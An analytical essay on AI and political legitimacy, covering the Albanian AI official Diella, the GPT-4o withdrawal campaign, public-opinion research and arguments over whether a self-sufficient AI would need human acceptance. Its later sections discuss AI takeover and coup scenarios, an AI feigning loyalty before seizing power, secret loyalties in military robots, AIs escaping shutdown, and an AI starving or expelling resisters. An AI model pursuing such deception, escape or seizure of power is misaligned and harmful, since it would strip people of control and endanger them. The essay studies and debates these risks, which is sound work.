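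In December 2025, prosecutors accused the heads of AKSHI of rigging the agency's own tenders, as Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reports. The allegations include kickbacks hidden in wine boxes. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. The director and deputy director had been placed under house arrest, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

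Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. But prosecutors also suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If they are right, even software that scored the bids perfectly would not have protected him.

Anila Bisha, the actress who was the model for Diella's face, says she agreed to the use of her image only on e-Albania and has taken the government to court. The government denies misusing her image.

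### The campaign for GPT-4o

Some users were devoted to GPT-4o, although it had no public office and no prime minister's backing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day without warning. Users protested on Reddit and, under the hashtag #keep4o, on X. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities and promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

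In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work and disliked having to start again with a model that behaved differently. Others described it as a friend or companion. Lai found that the loss of choice turned these private complaints into a collective protest, because people who had lost different things could all object that OpenAI had decided for them.

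Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) found similar attachments in *"My Boyfriend is AI"*, an analysis of 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Many members became attached while using a chatbot for something else. They reported feeling less lonely, and some wrote of grief when an update changed their companion's personality. Both studies are good evidence of what attached users value, but neither can be used to estimate how common such attachment is, because people who felt nothing for GPT-4o had little reason to post.

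OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users excessively. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Other families sued later. In September OpenAI began diverting some emotionally sensitive conversations to other models, which angered the campaigners again.

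On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its popularity because people on the free plan could not choose it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% was hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

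The campaign therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and won its users two weeks' notice. It worked the first time largely because the protesters were customers who could cancel their subscriptions in the week of an important launch. Bringing back an old model also cost OpenAI little. By February there were fewer of these customers, and keeping the model carried legal risk.

The campaigners' devotion to GPT-4o does not show that it had what Max Weber called charismatic authority, though that also begins with devotion. A charismatic leader's followers think they have a duty to obey him, and they expect others to recognize him too. The campaigners mostly asked for a choice of product. Someone who loved GPT-4o could want it back without thinking it had a right to command her, let alone her neighbors. She may still have followed its advice, but she could stop whenever she liked.

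### What people say about AI in government

Some polls suggest that people would accept giving AI far more power than an adviser has. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support was 51% among Europeans and about 75% among Chinese respondents, while 60% of Americans were opposed. The question was hypothetical, and some of the support probably reflected irritation with politicians.

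The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public involvement in decisions about AI, regularly surveys about a thousand people across dozens of countries. It has found that people tend to trust their AI chatbot more than their elected representatives and more than the companies that make the chatbots.

These answers compare very different jobs. A chatbot helps with a cover letter and agrees with complaints about the boss, while a representative votes to raise taxes when half the voters may have wanted somebody else in office. A patient may trust her dentist more than her senator without wanting the dentist to write the tax code. The low trust in AI companies also matters, because the company can change the chatbot overnight, as GPT-4o's users discovered.

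Experiments can come closer to measuring legitimacy by describing a decision and varying who makes it. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) told each of 572 people that either politicians alone, an AI system alone, or the two together made EU policy. People rated politicians alone highest on how well citizens could take part. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard AI acting alone as illegitimate.

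Human involvement thus removed most of the objection in that experiment. It may do so too easily, because an official who approves every recommendation within seconds still fits the description "politicians and AI together" but contributes little to the decisions.

Accuracy also matters. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in AI* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI decisions to be understandable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between an understandable system and a more accurate one, they put accuracy first, most strongly in those same situations.

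Explaining an official decision can still change how people regard it. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this with two Dutch scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving people the reasons for a decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection. The effect was inconsistent across the scenarios, so an explanation may not always help.

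In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about AI judges. People thought human judges were fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons people could follow. They seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough. If so, that preference could fade as AI improves.

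All these experiments asked about imaginary decisions. People who call an AI judge fair in a questionnaire may react differently if a real one rules that they must give up their house.

### Authority by delegation

One argument for accepting AI authority draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already had reason to do. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive should follow her guide, even if she can't understand his reasoning. If people let an AI make judgments for them for years and do better as a result, it could earn authority in the same way.

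Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks the most promising routes for a vastly superior AI are this one and that of a trustee who must act in people's interests and whom they can dismiss. But he points out that Raz's argument depends on subjects being able to judge the authority's record. He also cites the philosopher David Estlund's warning that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss. An accountant may understand a family's finances better than the family does, but she can't order them to sell the car.

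Legislatures already delegate power to experts such as central bankers. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can watch what the bankers do and take the power back. If an AI understands its overseers far better than they understand it, they are less able to watch what it does and to take back its power.

Suppose an AI decides benefit claims and gets 10% of them wrong, and an appeals panel rechecks 50 at random. If the panel recognizes every mistake it sees, the chance that it finds none is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so it will almost certainly find a mistake even without knowing how the AI reasons. But if the cases are so complicated that the panel recognizes only one mistake in ten, the chance that it finds none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, and the AI would probably pass the inspection with the same error rate.

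Rost tests such an AI against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting the AI's powers and making sure government could survive its failure. The other two failures are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and that they would live under something able to interfere with them at will, even if it never did. Fixing those would need new political theory.

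His argument is strongest where results are hard to judge. People can tell whether a bridge stands without understanding engineering, but they may never know whether a different tax policy would have been better. He may underestimate how much other AI systems could help overseers, though the overseers would then have to trust those systems. His six requirements mostly concern whether authority is rightful, and people could believe in an AI's right to rule even if it met none of them, just as many English people came to believe in the Norman kings' right to rule.

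Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance doesn't produce that belief. His main evidence is social media, which made public speech cheaper and more widely available while the public increasingly asked why a few companies should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make individual decisions less arbitrary without justifying Meta's power to make them.

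He proposes that institutions the public already recognizes should write the rules for important AI systems and explain them in terms that local people find credible. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial review of it. A short letter of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, plus published rules that don't change without notice, could be enough, and he doesn't demand an explanation of every output. A parliament or court would then serve as a legitimating agent, as Parliament did for the Tudors.

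Diella met few of these conditions. The responsible person was clear, but losing bidders had no published account of how Diella would judge their bids. A working appeals system would also have given the public better evidence of Diella's honesty than Rama's promises did.

The legal label may matter less if officials come to depend on such a system. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems already act as centers of power and that policy should treat them as a fourth kind of actor, beside people, the state and businesses. This claim is about what the systems do, not whether they are persons, so it is compatible with the Albanian ruling. A program with no legal capacity could decide who gets every contract in the country if the officials who sign them never disagree with it. The bidders would then be obeying the officials, and the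 officials would be relying on the program, without anyone having accepted its right to rule.

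## Whether an AI that no longer needed people would need their acceptance

Even if Albanian officials approved everything Diella recommended, Diella would still depend on many people. Technicians would run its servers, other workers would keep the electricity on, and courts and police would enforce the contracts. William I and the East German Communists depended on people in similar ways, whether or not those people accepted their rule.

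Some researchers expect AI systems eventually to run power plants, factories and armies without people. If such a system had its own goals and had gained enough wealth or force to rule, would it need people to accept its rule? The question is hypothetical, so the answers rest on argument and on comparisons with human rulers.

### What acceptance gives a ruler

A ruler whom people accept gets willing labor, honest information, secure property, and some protection from sabotage and revolt. An AI could replace some of these more easily than others.

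States need citizens to work, fight and pay taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even tax collection depends mostly on people complying voluntarily. If machines did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can use oil money to buy the loyalty of its army and leading families and needs little from anyone else.

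An AI that ruled human workers by fear would face Wintrobe's dilemma, because a frightened engineer might hide a cracked turbine until it failed. If machines ran the power plant, a sensor could report the crack, and the AI would no longer depend on the engineer to do so. It would still have reason to find out whether he planned to blow up the turbine, and surveillance like China's would give it only part of the answer.

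Owning a data center is useful only if others respect the claim. While people run the courts, banks and power companies, an AI needs them to accept that it owns the building. If people no longer ran these institutions, the AI might need acceptance only from those strong enough to take the building away, who could be other AIs.

Sabotage and revolt are harder to deal with because people the AI doesn't need can still harm it. For example, a worker replaced by a robot can cut a power cable as easily as before.

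Scholars disagree about which of these needs made past rulers share power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the explanations for the rise of democracy and emphasizes rulers' need for taxpayers, educated workers and soldiers. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around the time of a major war.

Von Knebel doubts that rulers shared power mainly because they feared revolt, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. If von Knebel is right, rulers would lose most of their historical reasons for sharing power once machines did the fighting and the work.

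The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the elite's fear of revolution. In their model, which *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adopts, an elite gives everyone else just enough to make revolution not worthwhile. Suppose a revolution has a 20% chance of success, and people would gain 100 if it succeeded but lose 10 by attempting it. Their expected gain is 10, so the elite has to offer them about that much. If robot soldiers cut the chance of success to 5%, people can expect to lose 5 by revolting, so the elite doesn't have to offer them anything.

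The danger of revolution also comes and goes, so people have little reason to believe promises that a ruler makes only while the danger lasts. On this view, elites extended the vote because a right to vote is harder to take back than a promise. *Crisis without Collapse* concedes that the basic model has a weakness, because its elite always gives way in time and no revolution ever happens.

### What force and acceptance would cost

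A calculation with invented numbers can separate the cost of getting people to work from the cost of stopping them from resisting. Suppose an AI rules a country of 100 million people and needs N million of them to work for it. A willing worker produces 100 units of value a year. A worker under threat produces 50, and monitoring him costs another 10. Force therefore costs 60 units per worker in lost output and monitoring. Gaining acceptance costs 40 units per worker in concessions, such as higher pay and a say over working hours.

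The AI also has to prevent resistance from all 100 million people, whether they work or not. Suppose guards and surveillance cost 2 units per person, while keeping people content enough not to resist costs 3. The total cost, in millions of units, is then 60N + 200 for force and 40N + 300 for acceptance.

| Workers the AI needs | Labor by force | Labor by acceptance | Total by force | Total by acceptance |
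|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,300 |
| 5 million | 300 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 2 | 203 | 302 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 |

With 50 million workers, acceptance is much cheaper than force. As the number of workers falls, both labor bills shrink toward zero, and so does the difference between them. Below 5 million workers, force is cheaper overall, but only because I assumed that guarding people costs less than satisfying them. If keeping a person content cost 1 unit instead of 3, acceptance would be cheaper for any number of workers.

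The concessions per worker might also change. If only 50,000 specialists could repair the country's chip factories, they might demand far more than 40 units each. But an AI might find it much easier to threaten 50,000 people than 50 million.

Once N reaches zero, only the cost of preventing resistance remains. A very productive AI economy could easily afford the 300 million units needed to keep people content, which 3 million willing workers produce in a year. But the AI could also reduce that cost by killing or expelling people, and the calculation includes no reason not to. Such a reason would have to come from the AI's own goals or from someone able to punish it.

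### How soon AI could do without human labor

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the point at which N would reach zero. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Among other things, robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. The AIs would also have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

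Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk where he debated Cotra, Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never arrive.

Lee's main reason is that new machines usually spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he saw a sidewalk delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't. He thinks robot hands are much worse than human hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week will never pay for itself.

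Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to manage without people. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing, isn't in the textbooks.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' unwritten skills because it would be profitable, and she thinks an intelligent enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. A superintelligent AI might do without humanoid robots by designing tiny machines that reproduce themselves.

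Robots also take time to build because, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they are physical objects and can't be copied as easily as software. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. If none wear out, the total passes 5 million in the ninth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. A forecast of when an AI population could do without people therefore depends heavily on how many robots it would need.

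Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AIs would still need once robots did most physical work. Both think today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day keep an AI population going with help from only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would still take tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the exact number. Robots might do 99% of a mining job in Chile, for example, but someone would have to be there to do the rest, and the same would be true of crawl spaces and telephone poles all over the world.

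The disagreement over how many people an AI would need matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand could rely on people who wanted to help it or whom it had threatened, while one that needed tens of millions would have to govern something like a country. Lee thinks that a decade or more before an AI became fully self-sufficient, it could in theory run a whole society by giving orders to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

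An AI could be able to survive without people and still gain from them. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguished three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can just barely keep it going without people, parity when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

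For example, suppose people and AIs together make 100 chips a day, and the AIs could make 10 a day by themselves. The AIs have reached adequacy, but they would lose 90 chips a day by driving the people away. A self-sufficient AI might therefore have good reason to bargain with people until it approached supremacy.

In that post, Cotra thought AI research was already very close to adequacy. She expected parity in research about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She expected AIs to reach the same milestones later in making the chips, power and everything else they run on. Lee hasn't published a newer forecast.

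### Gaining power while people were still necessary

An AI that depended on tens of millions of people might not need them to accept its rule. Liberman found that ruthless conquerors have made unwilling populations work for them. But those conquerors had armies, and an AI would have to get one before it could do the same.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes one way AI could remove the need for human support in a coup. A coup now requires willing soldiers. Soldiers in established democracies are rarely willing, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If robots replaced enough soldiers, one person who controlled the robots could seize power without any human supporters.

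A coup using military robots would not require replacing the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. A president might persuade the military to buy robots that put his orders above the law. An AI company might build secret loyalties into military systems, or somebody might hack them. Someone with far better AI than everyone else might build a private robot army before the government noticed.

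Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about heads of state, generals and AI company executives seizing power. But they also point out that an AI might pretend to be loyal, help one of these people to power, and then take it from them. A human or AI ruler could replace human helpers with AI after the coup, so strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect. Such a ruler might not need even the six men who, in La Boétie's account, keep a tyrant in power.

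The plan could fail if the robots could refuse orders. Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and dividing control of it among several officials. A would-be ruler would then have to win over the officials or find orders that the robots would accept as legal. Such robots could leave him with much the same problem that Hume's sultan had with his guards.

Matthew Barnett thinks AIs are more likely to gain power through trade and law than through a coup. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that the first AIs with long-term goals of their own will be too weak to take over. Because people will be able to alter them or shut them down at any time, he expects these AIs to try to escape or argue for their freedom. He proposes giving them some legal freedom so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive anyone.

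The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. As *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights* summarizes their reasoning, a bare promise not to harm AIs wouldn't be credible, because people could break it as soon as keeping it was no longer in their interest. Regular trade would give both sides something to lose.

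Suppose an AI gains 10 a month by trading with a company and could gain 50 by cheating once, which would end the trade. The AI does better by staying honest if it expects the trade to last more than five months. But if automation reduces its monthly gain to 1, it has to expect the trade to last more than 50 months. Trade is therefore a better safeguard while people have something valuable to sell.

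Barnett is more optimistic about the period after that. He expects automation to create so much wealth that investments, family, charity and government welfare will easily support everyone. In the earlier calculation, keeping people content would then cost the AI almost nothing compared with what it had.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose power even if AIs obeyed the law. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and workers would lose their wages and their ability to strike. Governments would get more of their money from AI companies and less from voters. Officials would rely on AI for advice, and eventually for drafting and interpreting the law. People might go on voting, but the state would have less reason to care what they wanted.

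In this scenario, nobody has to win acceptance for a new ruler, because people keep obeying the courts and ministries they already recognize while control of those institutions moves elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues also explain how legal trade could leave people destitute in a rich economy. If AIs could make more profitable use of land and energy, they could outbid people for both and push up the price of food and heating. Barnett's welfare programs could prevent this, but only if governments still had a reason to pay for them.

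In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out organized opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, as though people would do nothing as they lost their place in society. In his view, conflict could begin well before AI was powerful enough to cause the harm people feared, because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

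American voters' rejection of data centers in 2026 supports him on this point. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would resist. They argue that companies and countries that refused to use AI would lose out to those that used it, and that AI companies could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. People would also have the most leverage early on, when AI had done them the least harm. Opposition might therefore slow the process without stopping it, unless people acted on fears about the future before they lost their jobs.

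### Whether robots could hold territory

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if rulers no longer needed many soldiers. It recounts a common theory that guns helped democracy spread by making wars depend on large numbers of ordinary men. Robots might reverse this, since a state could produce weapons no matter how unpopular it was, and robot soldiers might obey orders that human soldiers would refuse. One reader objected that pikes, longbows and guns were clearly beating armored horsemen by about 1500, centuries before democracy spread.

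The readers' main argument was about occupation. One reader argued that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Insurgents choose where to attack, so the defender has to guard every road and power line. The reader concluded that even a ruler who wanted only raw materials would need legitimacy, or at least a settlement with the local people.

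Another reader replied that the robots would only have to protect the resources needed to build more robots, and that the ruler could ignore what everyone else thought. A third thought the two sides understood the situation in much the same way and disagreed mainly about whether a ruler would be willing to carry out mass killing.

Neither side had direct evidence about robot armies, and the experience of human occupiers may not apply to them. Human soldiers get tired and homesick, and voters at home become unwilling to pay for them. A self-sufficient AI would have no such voters. It would also have less to protect, because it wouldn't need shops, schools or tax offices. It might build its mines and power plants in deserts, where few people could reach them.

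The German occupation of France is evidence that an unwilling population cannot always keep an occupier from its resources. But the Germans used French officials to collect what they wanted, and they shot hostages. An AI without local collaborators would have to do more of this work itself.

A small chance of losing control could add up over repeated revolts. The reader who thought occupiers needed legitimacy estimated that governments lose between 5% and 20% of such conflicts. An AI with a 10% chance of losing each of ten separate revolts would have about a 65% chance of losing at least one. Losing its only advanced chip factory could matter much more than losing a mine.

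A self-sufficient AI that refused to kill or expel people might therefore still want a settlement with them. One willing to kill or expel them might not, and it wouldn't necessarily have to shoot anyone. If it controlled the food supply, it could starve a rebellious region, as Stalin's officials did in Ukraine.

### Whether AIs would need to trust one another

An AI strong enough to ignore people might still have to deal with other AIs. Whether that would protect people depends partly on whether AIs could respect one another's property while taking ours.

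Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think such an AI could do without people's acceptance. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice decide by running across a board, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Soares and Yudkowsky can't say when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but they are confident the mice would not stay in charge.

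They also reject the idea that an AI would get a bad reputation by stealing from people. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't worry his neighbors, because they know he treats hens and people differently. If AIs drew a similar line between themselves and people, they could take everything we owned and still trade safely with one another.

Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would have trouble drawing that line. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, seize about a trillion dollars' worth of property in Alaska, and easily win the war that followed. Guive thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterward. AIs that had seen others seize human property would similarly wonder who was next. He therefore wants AIs to own property under existing law, so that they have a stake in preserving that law. Unlike Salib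 and Goldstein, he thinks this could protect people even after human labor was worthless.

The comparison with Alaska is weaker than it looks, since people in Ohio think of Alaskans as fellow citizens with the same rights, and the farmer's neighbors don't think of hens that way. Guive's argument would be stronger if AIs and people had complicated claims on each other's property. For example, if one AI had lent money to a human landlord, another AI that seized the building would also be taking the lender's collateral. But the AIs could agree to repay such loans and divide up the rest.

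Guive accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else, because it would have nobody to reassure. He sees a 5% to 10% chance of a rapid feedback loop in which AI software improves itself, and expects different AIs to join the human economy gradually. Cotra's forecast, in which AI research goes from parity to supremacy within a year, leaves much less time for gradual entry. Soares and Yudkowsky think a single AI could come to dominate, but that people would be in danger whether or not one did.

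If there were several powerful AIs, they might not need to trust one another as much as people do. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build another AI to represent them all. People couldn't join agreements made in these ways, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

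Guive doubts that inspection would work so well. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and an AI might not want to reveal its abilities to a rival. If two AIs built a third to enforce their agreement, one of the two could hide a flaw in it. AIs would then still have to judge one another partly by past behavior, perhaps including how they had treated people.

That record would matter most to weaker AIs. An older model might reasonably worry that newer ones would treat it as they had treated people, especially if the newer ones had justified taking human property by saying that people were slow and easily beaten. Guive also thinks that AIs with many different levels of ability would find it harder to agree on who should have property rights. The strongest AIs might not care what the weaker ones thought, but they would have to if they needed their help.

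An AI ruler might not be able to rely even on its own robots. Forethought warns that military systems could have secret loyalties or share a flaw that lets an attacker take over many of them at once. An AI might therefore have to worry about who else could give its guards orders, much as Roman emperors had to worry about what their guards thought of them.
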